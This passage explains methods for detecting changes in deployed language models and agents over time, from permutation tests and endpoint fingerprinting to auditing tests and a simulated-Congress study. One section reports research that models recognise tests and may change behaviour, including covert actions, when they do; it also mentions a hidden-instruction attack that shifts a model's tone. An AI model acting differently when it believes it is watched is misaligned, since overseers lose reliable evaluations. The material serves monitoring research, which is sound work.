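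With reasoning off, the drift grew steadily with the share of harmful training answers, from 4.7 points at 25 per cent to 15.0 at 50 per cent and 42.9 at 100 per cent. With reasoning on, Kaplan found no detectable drift until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. The same contrast appeared on medical questions that were not in the training data, where the copy trained on 75 per cent harmful answers gave harmful advice in 2 per cent of its answers with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off.

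Very little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, reduced the 75 per cent copy's drift from 20.9 to 4.7 points. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. Reasoning also pushed every version towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to detect, but this effect is too small to explain a 30-point gap.

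Measurements collected only with long reasoning could miss a change that affects users of a faster setting. If the product or API offers both settings, it is worth running at least part of the query set with each.

The study does not establish how common such hidden drift is. Both models are small, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately by fine-tuning them. The study did not include closed models or providers' own updates, and the results for most levels of harmful training come from a single training run each. The comparisons with reasoning on also used different servers, and a change of server alone can shift the results by up to 3 points. That could matter for a difference of 1.2 points, but it can't explain a difference of 30 points.

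Averaging scores across unrelated questions can hide a large change in one group, so how a monitor groups its questions matters. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, Kaplan found that the overall score of a copy trained only on harmful answers fell by just 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

### Judges and raters that change

So far the scoring has stayed the same, but it may change over several months. A constant scoring error is relatively harmless because, as Kaplan notes, biases that a judge (a model that scores answers) has both before and after a change cancel in the comparison. They cancel completely only if the judge adds the same amount to every score. Kaplan's classifier recognised 77 per cent of known harmful medical answers. With such a classifier, if the true rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the measured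 rate would rise from 7.7 to 15.4 per cent, which understates the change by nearly a quarter.

A judge that changes between dates is more troublesome, because it can make an unchanged system appear to drift. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system at a large American retailer in which OpenAI's o3 model scores product recommendations every four hours. They warn that the model behind an API can change without notice, but do not report that this happened to them.

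Their evidence that a silent model update would matter comes from changing the judge's instructions. They measured quality by AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a bad recommendation below a good one. A new prompt lowered o3's AUC from 0.871 to 0.829 and GPT-5's from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing. A silent update might have a smaller or larger effect, but the figures show how much a judge can depend on details unrelated to the answers it scores.

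People's standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can pick a winner, declare a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The model versions in each pair were fixed, yet the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs that visitors compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

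Visitors who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. This suggests that they had come to expect more, not that they had become worse at telling good answers from bad. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, so it did not come only from new, more demanding visitors. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty and language of the prompts and for changes to the website.

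The data can't fully establish the cause. The published votes did not include the text of the prompts or answers, so the controls may have missed some change in what people asked. The researchers also could not tell whether visitors had raised their standards or had begun to read more closely. Either would mislead a monitor. Of 18 frequently judged models that had not changed, 17 would have seemed to get worse.

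Chen and colleagues found that other unchanged models could serve as a reference. For each of the 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in votes using only pairs without that model, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A monitor that relies on human raters can do something similar by mixing old and new answers, hiding the dates and having the same people rate them all in one sitting.

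With an AI judge, the equivalent remedy is to keep every answer and rescore the whole series with one judge whose version and instructions are fixed. An open model on the researcher's own hardware is the safest choice, because no provider can update or withdraw it. Kaplan kept the models' answers and later rescored them with a second judge, which used a seven-point scale. Nesen and colleagues suggest periodically rescoring a fixed set of examples, which would reveal a change in the judge while the main series continues.

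Rescoring makes the scores comparable, but the judge will still miss anything it can't detect, such as a subtle political slant, on every date. A pinned judge may also make new errors when the world changes. If its training ended before an election, it may mark the new senator's name as a mistake, so that its error rate jumps on the date under study. Giving the judge a list of facts for each date would help with factual questions, but not with judgements of tone or balance.

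### Questions that look like tests

A model may also answer differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. There is much better evidence that models recognise tests than that recognising them changes their answers to ordinary questions.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on an AUC-like scale, where 0.5 is chance. Among the closed models, the newest from each company scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, the results do not show whether a model would consider the question unprompted or act on its answer.

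Experiments from 2025 suggest that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test. Other studies have found that models that mention being tested also refuse more often, but this is weaker evidence because an obviously harmful request may both look like a test and call for a refusal.

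Kaplan found evidence against this. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like tests. Across the 30 self-interest stems, answers to the most test-like ones drifted no more than answers to the rest. In one condition, Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt before each question. The model mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 75 per cent of the questions, but its answers did not drift. However, Kaplan did not compare these questions with real users' questions or study a model that deliberately hides a change.

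Counting how often a model mentions a test is also an unreliable measure of whether it has noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between tests and ordinary conversations. But when the models took a test of honesty, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had noticed. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

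For a monitor that compares dates, a change in how readily an agent recognises tests matters more than constant recognition. If an agent always treats a question as a test, its answers may differ from those that real users get, but they can still be comparable over time. A new model that is better at spotting tests could break that comparison, because it might answer the query set more cautiously than its predecessor while answering real users just as before. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

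Ordinary wording should reduce the risk. A voter would type "When do polls close in Ohio?", whereas a request to choose between two labelled options looks like an exam question. A researcher can also ask a small set of real users' questions, with the users' permission, alongside the query set. If the agent's answers change on the researcher's questions but not on similar ones from users, the agent may be responding to the test.

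## Testing one system for change between dates

With only a few answers, a permutation test is short enough to work through by hand.

### A permutation test by hand

Suppose a monitor asks one question three times on each of two dates. To keep the arithmetic simple, each answer's embedding is a single number instead of several hundred. The embeddings are 0, 1 and 1 on the first date and 3, 4 and 4 on the second.

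The test needs a measure of how far apart the two sets are. Energy distance compares the gaps between answers from different dates with the gaps between answers from the same date:

energy distance = 2 × (average gap between the dates) − (average gap within the first date) − (average gap within the second date)

Pairing each answer from the first date with each answer from the second gives nine pairs. Their gaps add up to 27, so the average gap is 3. Within the first date there are also nine pairs, counting both orders and each answer paired with itself. Four of these have a gap of 1 and five have a gap of 0, so the average is 4/9. The average within the second date is also 4/9. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 3 − 4/9 − 4/9 = 46/9, or about 5.1.

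If the agent hasn't changed, all 20 ways of dividing the six answers into two groups of three were equally likely. The original split gives 46/9, and so does the split with the two dates swapped. Six other splits give 14/9, and the remaining twelve give 6/9. Two of the 20 splits are therefore at least as extreme as the original, so *p* = 2/20 = 0.10.

With three replicates per date, a test on a single question can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however different the answers are. There are only 20 ways to split the six answers between the dates, and the original split and its mirror image always give the same distance, so the smallest possible *p* is 2/20, or 0.1. Four replicates per date allow 70 splits, which lowers the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03. Adding questions also lowers it. If the test shuffles the labels within each question and adds up the distances, two questions with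 three replicates per date allow 400 combinations, and the minimum is 4/400, or 0.01.

With real embeddings, the gap is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. With twenty-five replicates per date, there are about 126 trillion possible splits, so a program tries a few thousand at random.

Energy distance can also detect changes that leave the average unchanged. Suppose an agent's answers about a Senate race are all neutral before an event, and afterwards half favour one party and half favour the other. The average slant is still neutral, but the energy distance is clearly above zero because the later answers are far from the earlier ones.

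### Comparing samples of answers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which applies this calculation to endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve a model. The system sends a fixed set of prompts to the endpoint repeatedly, making 800 requests in total. It keeps only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer and turns it into an embedding. These embeddings form the endpoint's "fingerprint", which usually takes no more than ten minutes to collect.

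To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt, adds up the results and shuffles the labels within each prompt to get a *p*-value. Its formula doesn't pair an answer with itself, which would give 14/3 instead of 46/9 in the example above, but the same *p*-value.

The system takes a new fingerprint every few hours, compares it with a baseline, and combines the *p*-values from these comparisons into a running measure of evidence for change. When that measure passes a threshold, the system reports a "change event" and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

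Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and changing one thing at a time:

| What they changed | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Software that runs the model | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit to 8-bit weights | 1 |
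| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The small change in temperature therefore took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect. There were no false alarms, but the stable period before each change was only a few fingerprints long, so the experiment is weak evidence about how many to expect over several months.

The system also monitored commercial endpoints that offered the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, had no change events, while nearly every fingerprint at another provider, DeepInfra, triggered one. This is probably because some providers spread requests over different machines and software, so their answers vary all the time. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable.

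Using only the first token keeps the requests cheap but discards most of the answer. "I can't recommend a candidate" and "I would choose the incumbent" both start with "I". Switching to a new model would probably still change the first tokens of some other answers, but a narrow change in how an agent handles one topic might not.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare longer stretches of text. They typically collect ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts from each of two sources. One source is the API under test, and the other can be a published copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It then adds the average similarities within the two sets of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the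 sets. The result, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), has the same structure as energy distance, but with the signs reversed because it uses similarities instead of gaps.

In simulations with 250 answers from each source, the test's median power was 77.4 per cent against models with lower numerical precision or a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected one round of fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A test with general prompts can therefore detect fine-tuning done for a quite different purpose, at least when the fine-tuning affects the whole model.

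Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, so rounding did not explain every difference.

Matching tokens by position makes the test very sensitive to how an answer begins. "Polls close at 8 pm" and "The polls close at 8 pm" have no matching positions, because the extra word shifts every token by one position. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to open its refusals with an apology. This test would probably have registered a large change even where the rest of the refusal was the same.

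*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that passing the test does not prove that a service runs the advertised model. The test covers only the prompts and answers in the sample.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

A monitor needs far fewer requests if it uses prompts that reveal even tiny changes in the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* with a method called B3IT. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

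A model gives each possible next token a score. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores *a* and *b*, the probability of the first at temperature *T* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/*T*))

This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are tied. Suppose an update raises *a* by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only to 50.25 per cent, a change that would take an enormous sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99 per cent, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now nearly always produces one. If the first token had already been ahead by a full point, its probability at the low temperature would have been almost 100 per cent before and after the update, and the monitor would have detected no change.

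Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and variation in how servers process requests make near-ties behave like ties. B3IT finds near-ties by sending many very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then sends up to five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token comes up. Each later check sends each of these prompts three times, which takes 15 requests if there are five prompts.

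Three answers are a very small sample. If the two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed. With five such prompts, the answers to every prompt would all match only about one time in 1,000, so the method averages the differences over the prompts. When monitoring commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

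They compared B3IT with other methods on nine small open models, which they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. B3IT reached 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. A temperature-zero version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step.

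Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78 per cent had at least one border input. In an earlier search, the researchers found border inputs for GPT-4o and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own API, but none for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 15,000 requests. They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the provider redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two more changes may reflect a similar replacement, and the cause of the other five is unknown.

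B3IT needs an API with a temperature setting, which consumer apps generally lack, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Its prompts are specific to a model, so a researcher may have to search for new ones after each change. For APIs that return the probability the model gave each token, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) describes a test based on average log probabilities. This test can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it needs only one token of output per request.

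A changed response to a border input shows that something is different but gives almost no indication of what. The prompts are single tokens, and which arbitrary word the model replies with is unimportant in itself.

### Features of style and tone

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measures properties of text that a person can interpret. The researchers had language models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They collected 2,000 reviews, 1,200 stories and 1,200 tweets from each OpenAI model. Programs then scored each text for features such as sentiment, variety of vocabulary and how analytical or confident the language was. Most of these programs look words up in a dictionary. One measure of emotional tone came from research on about 1,000 online diaries from around the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

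A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the two collections' scores on each feature. At each score, the test measures the share of texts in each collection that score that much or less, and it finds where the two shares differ most. If 70 per cent of the old texts score 0.5 or less for positive sentiment but only 40 per cent of the new ones do, the gap at 0.5 is 30 percentage points. The test then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the largest one found.

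Testing many features increases the risk of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 features a single *p*-value must fall below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This works when one feature changes a great deal. Fisher's method combines the *p*-values and is better suited to small changes in several features. Two features with *p* = 0.10 each give a combined *p* of about 0.056. But Fisher's method assumes the tests are independent, and two measures of emotional tone from the same texts are not.

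Dima and colleagues found that these features could distinguish between five older OpenAI models. They also explored whether the features could reveal an attack in which a hidden instruction in the prompt shifts the overall tone of a model's answers, though each answer looks ordinary on its own. A slight political slant would be similarly hard for an outsider to detect from single answers.

A result that shows which feature changed is easier to interpret than a single distance. However, an agent could start recommending a different party in the same style, without changing any of the features. Some features also respond to things they aren't meant to measure. Measures of vocabulary, for example, are sensitive to the length of a text, so shorter answers could look like a change in word choice.

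### Testing one chosen behaviour

A researcher who knows which behaviour matters can test it directly. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start with a program that scores each answer between 0 and 1 for that behaviour. Their main experiments used Google's Perspective API to score toxicity.

The test works like a series of bets that the behaviour has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and puts the same prompt to the old and new versions of the model. A small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, converts the two new scores into numbers, φ(old) and φ(new). If the scores differ systematically between versions, the network learns to make φ(old) larger on average. The test then multiplies the stake by

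(1 + φ(old) − φ(new)) / e^ε

where ε is the tolerance, the amount of change that the researcher is willing to ignore. It reports a change once the stake reaches 20. If the behaviour has changed by no more than the tolerance, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop early without raising the false-alarm rate above 5 per cent.

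If φ(old) exceeded φ(new) by exactly 0.2 on every prompt, a test with no tolerance would report a change after 17 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would take 37 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.2, the stake would shrink, and the test would never report a change.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

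They also fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity. The copies' average toxicity rose, and a test with a low tolerance detected a change in all five every time. The most toxic copy had been trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less often.

Choosing the tolerance is the hard part. Richter and colleagues based theirs on how much the toxicity scores changed when they altered the temperature and other sampling settings. That is sensible, but a tolerance in units of what the neural network can distinguish is hard to translate into harm to users. The estimated distance between the original and two of the fine-tuned versions also kept rising as the researchers added data. Kaplan's range of 5 percentage points is easier to explain and challenge.

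An outsider usually can't query the old version of a commercial model, but can use saved answers from it instead, because the test's calculation uses only scores. The test must then end when the saved answers run out. It also requires a program that can score the behaviour. Richter and colleagues note that deception is difficult to score this way, and that the test is not designed to find behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

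### Any change, or one that matters?

Most of these methods test whether anything in a sample of answers has changed. Behavioural shift auditing tests whether one chosen behaviour has changed.

| Method | What it compares | Size of one check | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | First token of each answer | 800 requests | Changes later in the answer |
| Model equality testing | Tokens at each position | About 250 answers | Very small changes in precision |
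| B3IT | First token on near-tied prompts | 15 requests, after an initial search | Any change at an endpoint without border inputs |
| Linguistic features | Style and tone | 1,200 to 2,000 texts of each kind | New content in the same style |
| Behavioural shift auditing | Scores for one behaviour | About 100 to a few thousand pairs of answers | Changes in every other behaviour |

A very sensitive general test can detect changes that make no difference to users. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change in a model served by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. New hardware can change the rounding, just as a different batch of prompts can, and if that reverses near-ties between tokens on many prompts, the distribution of first tokens shifts. The alarm was correct because the endpoint had changed, but Leshin and colleagues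 report no effect on answer quality. A voter asking about polling hours might well have noticed no difference.

Some technical faults do harm, however. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. A cheap general test might have detected the change sooner, but it couldn't have shown whether the cause was a serious fault or new hardware.

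The size of an overall difference in outputs is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that, across pairs of endpoints and models, the MMD accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. In one pair with a large MMD, both versions of a model failed nearly every task, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

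A test of one behaviour has the opposite weakness: it can miss changes in other behaviours. Suppose an agent starts naming a candidate in 5 per cent of its answers, always politely. Its toxicity scores stay the same, so a toxicity test will miss the change however many prompts it uses. A test for naming candidates would detect it but miss an increase in wrong registration deadlines.

General tests can also miss this kind of change, even though it is within their scope. If 5 per cent of the answers change completely and the rest stay the same, the energy distance is 0.05², or 1/400, of what it would be if every answer had changed. Ordinary variation in wording can easily hide a distance that small. Counting the answers that name a candidate removes that variation, so the minimum detectable drift for a rare behaviour is usually much smaller with a count than with a general test.

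What researchers measure matters more here than which statistical test they use. If they score each answer 1 for naming a candidate and 0 for declining, the energy distance becomes 2(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the shares of answers that name a candidate at each date. The permutation test works as before, but it is now sensitive only to changes in how often the system names a candidate. With embeddings of whole answers, the same test is sensitive to changes in content and wording in general.

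A monitor can run both kinds of test on the same saved answers. It makes sense to choose a few behaviours in advance, such as naming a candidate or giving a wrong deadline, correct for the number of tests, and add one general test for changes that nobody predicted. If only the general test detects a change, the researcher should read answers from both dates without knowing which is which, decide what seems different and write a rule for scoring it. The researcher should then apply the rule to fresh answers from the current system and to old answers set aside beforehand, because the answers that suggested the rule would almost certainly confirm it.

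## Testing a population of agents around an event

A researcher who monitors many agents at once, such as several companies' chatbots or one model with different users' histories, can test whether the whole group changes after an event. Bridgeford and Helm published a method for this, the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS), in December 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it for 2026. The method represents each agent's answers on each date as one point on a shared map, then tests whether the agents' points move between dates.

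### From answers to points on a map

For each agent, date and question, the program averages the embeddings of the replicates. With 100 questions and embeddings of 768 numbers, this gives a table of 76,800 numbers for each agent on each date. The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The program calculates this distance for every pair of tables, including pairs from different agents on different dates.

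Multidimensional scaling then finds points in a space with only a few dimensions whose distances match the original ones as closely as possible. If *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between tables *i* and *j*, it chooses the points *z* that minimise

sum over all pairs *i*, *j* of (‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ − *D*ᵢⱼ)²

where ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two points on the map. In practice, Bridgeford and Helm use a faster variant, classical multidimensional scaling. It reproduces the distances exactly if the map has enough dimensions and approximately if it does not.

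Suppose two agents, A and B, answer two questions before and after an event, and each embedding is a single number. Their average answers are:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A before | 0 | 0 |
| A after | 3 | 4 |
| B before | 6 | 8 |
| B after | 6 | 8 |

The distance between A before and after the event is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A was 10 away from B before the event and 5 away afterwards. These distances fit in one dimension, with A moving from 0 to 5 and B staying at 10. A could equally move from 10 to 5 with B staying at 0, because only the distances between points have meaning. The map shows that A moved halfway towards B, but not what either agent said.

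With few replicates, the averages are noisy and so are the points. For the single-date version of the method, Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) proved in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* that, for a fixed set of models and questions, the distances on the map approach their true values as the number of replicates grows. However, *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) points out that relying on results for very large samples is unrealistic because extra answers cost so much.

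Averaging an agent's answers removes information about how they are spread, and more replicates can't recover it. If the answers about a Senate race shift from neutral to an even split between the parties, the average may stay the same, and then the agent's point on the map does not move.

### Testing one agent or a group

To test one agent, the program measures the distance between its points on two dates. It then runs a permutation test on the agent's replicates, shuffling them within each question. After every shuffle, it recalculates the averages and places them on the existing map. The *p*-value is

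*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The program keeps the original map's axes for every shuffle because a new map might rotate or lose a dimension, making the distances incomparable.

For a group of agents, the program calculates the energy distance between the group's points on one date and its points on the other. It then swaps each agent's two dates with probability one half, recalculates the distance, and repeats the process many times. Swapping dates within agents preserves the lasting differences between them. A Republican's agent and a Democrat's may be far apart on both dates, and a test that pooled all the points would have to detect a small movement against that large difference.

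This test needs at least six agents before any change can reach the 0.05 threshold. Two agents allow only four patterns of swaps, and swapping both gives the same energy distance as swapping neither, so *p* can't fall below 2/4, or 0.5. Five agents allow 32 patterns, so the minimum is 2/32, or about 0.06.

The group test can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose 50 agents favour mask mandates and 50 oppose them, and then every agent switches sides. The group's points still cover the same parts of the map, so the energy distance is close to zero. Researchers who want to detect such changes also need the single-agent tests.

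Those tests take far more computing than the group test. For 99 agents and 1,000 shuffles, the program recalculates an agent's position on the map 99,000 times for each pair of dates. The group test calculates the distances between points once and then only shuffles the date labels.

### Power and false alarms in simulations

Bridgeford and Helm checked the tests on simulated data. Each simulated agent has a hidden position, and about half of the agents move between two dates. Each question reveals the hidden position from a different angle, and each replicate adds random noise. Only a few of the 200 dimensions contain real differences between agents, so the noise is much larger than the change.

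Adding agents made it easier to detect a change in any one of them. With 10 questions, 25 replicates and a small change, power rose from 55 per cent with two agents to 90 per cent with 100. Adding questions or replicates also helped. The extra agents make it easier to tell which directions on the map reflect real differences. However, the simulated agents all varied along the same few dimensions, which suits a shared map. Extra agents might help less in a mixed collection of chatbots, and Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that they tried only one type of simulation.

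The standard test used for comparison examines each question separately, ignores the other agents and combines the *p*-values by Fisher's method. With five agents and a small change, it had less than 15 per cent power, and TDKPS had nearly four times as much. The standard test's false-alarm rate also rose as the number of questions grew.

TDKPS had a smaller problem with false alarms. Its test of a single agent reported a change in 5 to 10 per cent of unchanged agents instead of the intended 5 per cent. Bridgeford and Helm attribute this to using the same answers to draw the map and test the agent. The map's axes fit the real data, including its chance differences, better than the shuffled data, so the real distance tends to look slightly too large by comparison.

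Their correction, sample splitting, randomly divides the replicates into two halves. The program draws the map from one half, then measures and shuffles the other. In a separate simulation with 25 agents and 10 questions, this brought the false-alarm rate close to 5 per cent but reduced power:

| Replicates per question | False alarms, all replicates | False alarms, split | Power, all replicates | Power, split |
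|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–10% | 4–5% | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| 50 | 7% | 5–6% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

Bridgeford and Helm suggest that more replicates would also bring the uncorrected test's false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, but in this simulation it was about 7 per cent with both 20 and 50 replicates. Splitting is the safer remedy, particularly for identifying which agents have changed.

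The group test's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 per cent without any correction. In a noisier simulation with 25 questions and 10 replicates, the test's power rose from about 50 per cent with 10 agents per group to more than 95 per cent with 80. Two standard tests that ignored the pairing of dates detected almost nothing in the same conditions.

A real event will often affect only some of the questions. Bridgeford and Helm simulated this with 20 questions, keeping the change on each affected question the same size:

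| Share of questions affected | Power, all replicates | Power, split |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% | 8% |
| 25% | 19% | 12% |
| 50% | 58% | 39% |
| 100% | 93% | 79% |

An agent that changed on a quarter of the questions would therefore go undetected about four times in five, although the test nearly always detects the same change when it affects every question. When the researchers enlarged the change on the affected questions to keep the total constant, power stayed between 87 and 92 per cent, or between 70 and 80 per cent with splitting. But if only one question in 20 changed, the change on that question had to be about 4.5 times as large to keep the total constant.

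These results favour testing the questions related to the event as a separate group. In the reduced design for one product, 30 of the 60 questions are close to the event. If the event affects only those 30, including the other 30 in the same test mostly adds noise. The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the answers, since trying many groupings would produce false alarms.

### Simulated members of Congress

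Bridgeford and Helm then applied the tests to their 99 congressional agents. The tweets came from a database that Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*. They report that it contains more than 3 million posts and retweets from members' official accounts since 2011. Bridgeford and Helm chose members who had served continuously from 2016 to 2025 and had posted more than 100 tweets by the end of March 2018.

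Every agent used the same model, Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410, which was instructed to answer in the first person as a named member of Congress, concisely and without lists or hashtags. The 14 dates were the ends of March and September in each year from 2018 to 2024, which gives 13 half-year steps. For each date, the program retrieved only tweets posted on or before that date.

For each query set and step, Bridgeford and Helm tested all 99 agents and looked at how many had small *p*-values. On the public-health questions, the four steps with the strongest evidence of change all fell within the first two years of the pandemic. The candy questions had no such pattern, and the political questions had only a slight one.

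They also ranked the steps by the average distance the agents moved, and used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare this ranking with each step's closeness to April 2021, the middle of the two-year window. A pair of steps agrees if the one closer to April 2021 also had the larger movement, and tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. For public health, tau was 0.51 (*p* = 0.014), so roughly three-quarters of the pairs agreed. It was 0.34 (*p* = 0.11) for general politics and 0.01 (*p* = 0.956) for candy and chocolate.

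The group test gave similar results. For Republicans, Democrats and all agents together, movement on the public-health questions was larger during the pandemic window than outside it. Steps with smaller group *p*-values also tended to have smaller combined *p*-values from the tests of single agents, with rank correlations of 0.69 for Republicans, 0.43 for Democrats and 0.62 for all agents. This agreement mainly shows that the group test, which takes less computation, can replace the single-agent tests when the question is about a group. It does not independently confirm the pandemic's effect, because both tests use the same answers.

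Bridgeford and Helm also checked whether the results depended on their technical choices. They repeated the group analysis of the public-health answers with four embedding models, and the steps came out in almost the same order each time, with rank correlations above 0.99. The number of tweets in the prompt mattered more, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.87 when they compared one, two and three tweets. This is unsurprising, because reading different tweets may change an agent's answers, while the choice of embedding model only affects how those answers are measured.

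Another check compared the retrieved tweets with random tweets by the same member. The retrieved tweets were more similar to the question in every case. Random tweets scored between 0.45 and 0.48 for similarity, and the median difference was 0.105 for public health, 0.154 for politics and 0.089 for candy. This is weak evidence that retrieval worked well, because a program that picks the most similar tweets will nearly always score higher than a random choice. None of these checks replaced the language model or used a second set of public-health questions.

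### How specific is the result?

The agents' answers changed under all three query sets, including the one about candy, so a detected change alone is little evidence that the pandemic affected them. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) describe tests between two dates as "zeroth-order" and warn that such tests flag any natural drift as a change.

In this system, the model and the prompt's wording never change, so an agent's distribution of answers to a question can drift naturally only when at least one of the two retrieved tweets changes. For example, answers to a question about frozen treats may shift if a new tweet about a local ice-cream shop displaces an older one. With 2,500 answers per agent, date and query set, the test can detect quite small shifts of this kind.

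Testing 99 agents over 13 steps also creates many opportunities for false alarms, because it requires 1,287 tests for each query set. If no agent had changed, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce about 64 reports of change, and a rate of 10 per cent about 129. But a constant false-alarm rate would not create a peak during the pandemic, so the timing of the reports and the contrast with the other questions are the evidence that matters.

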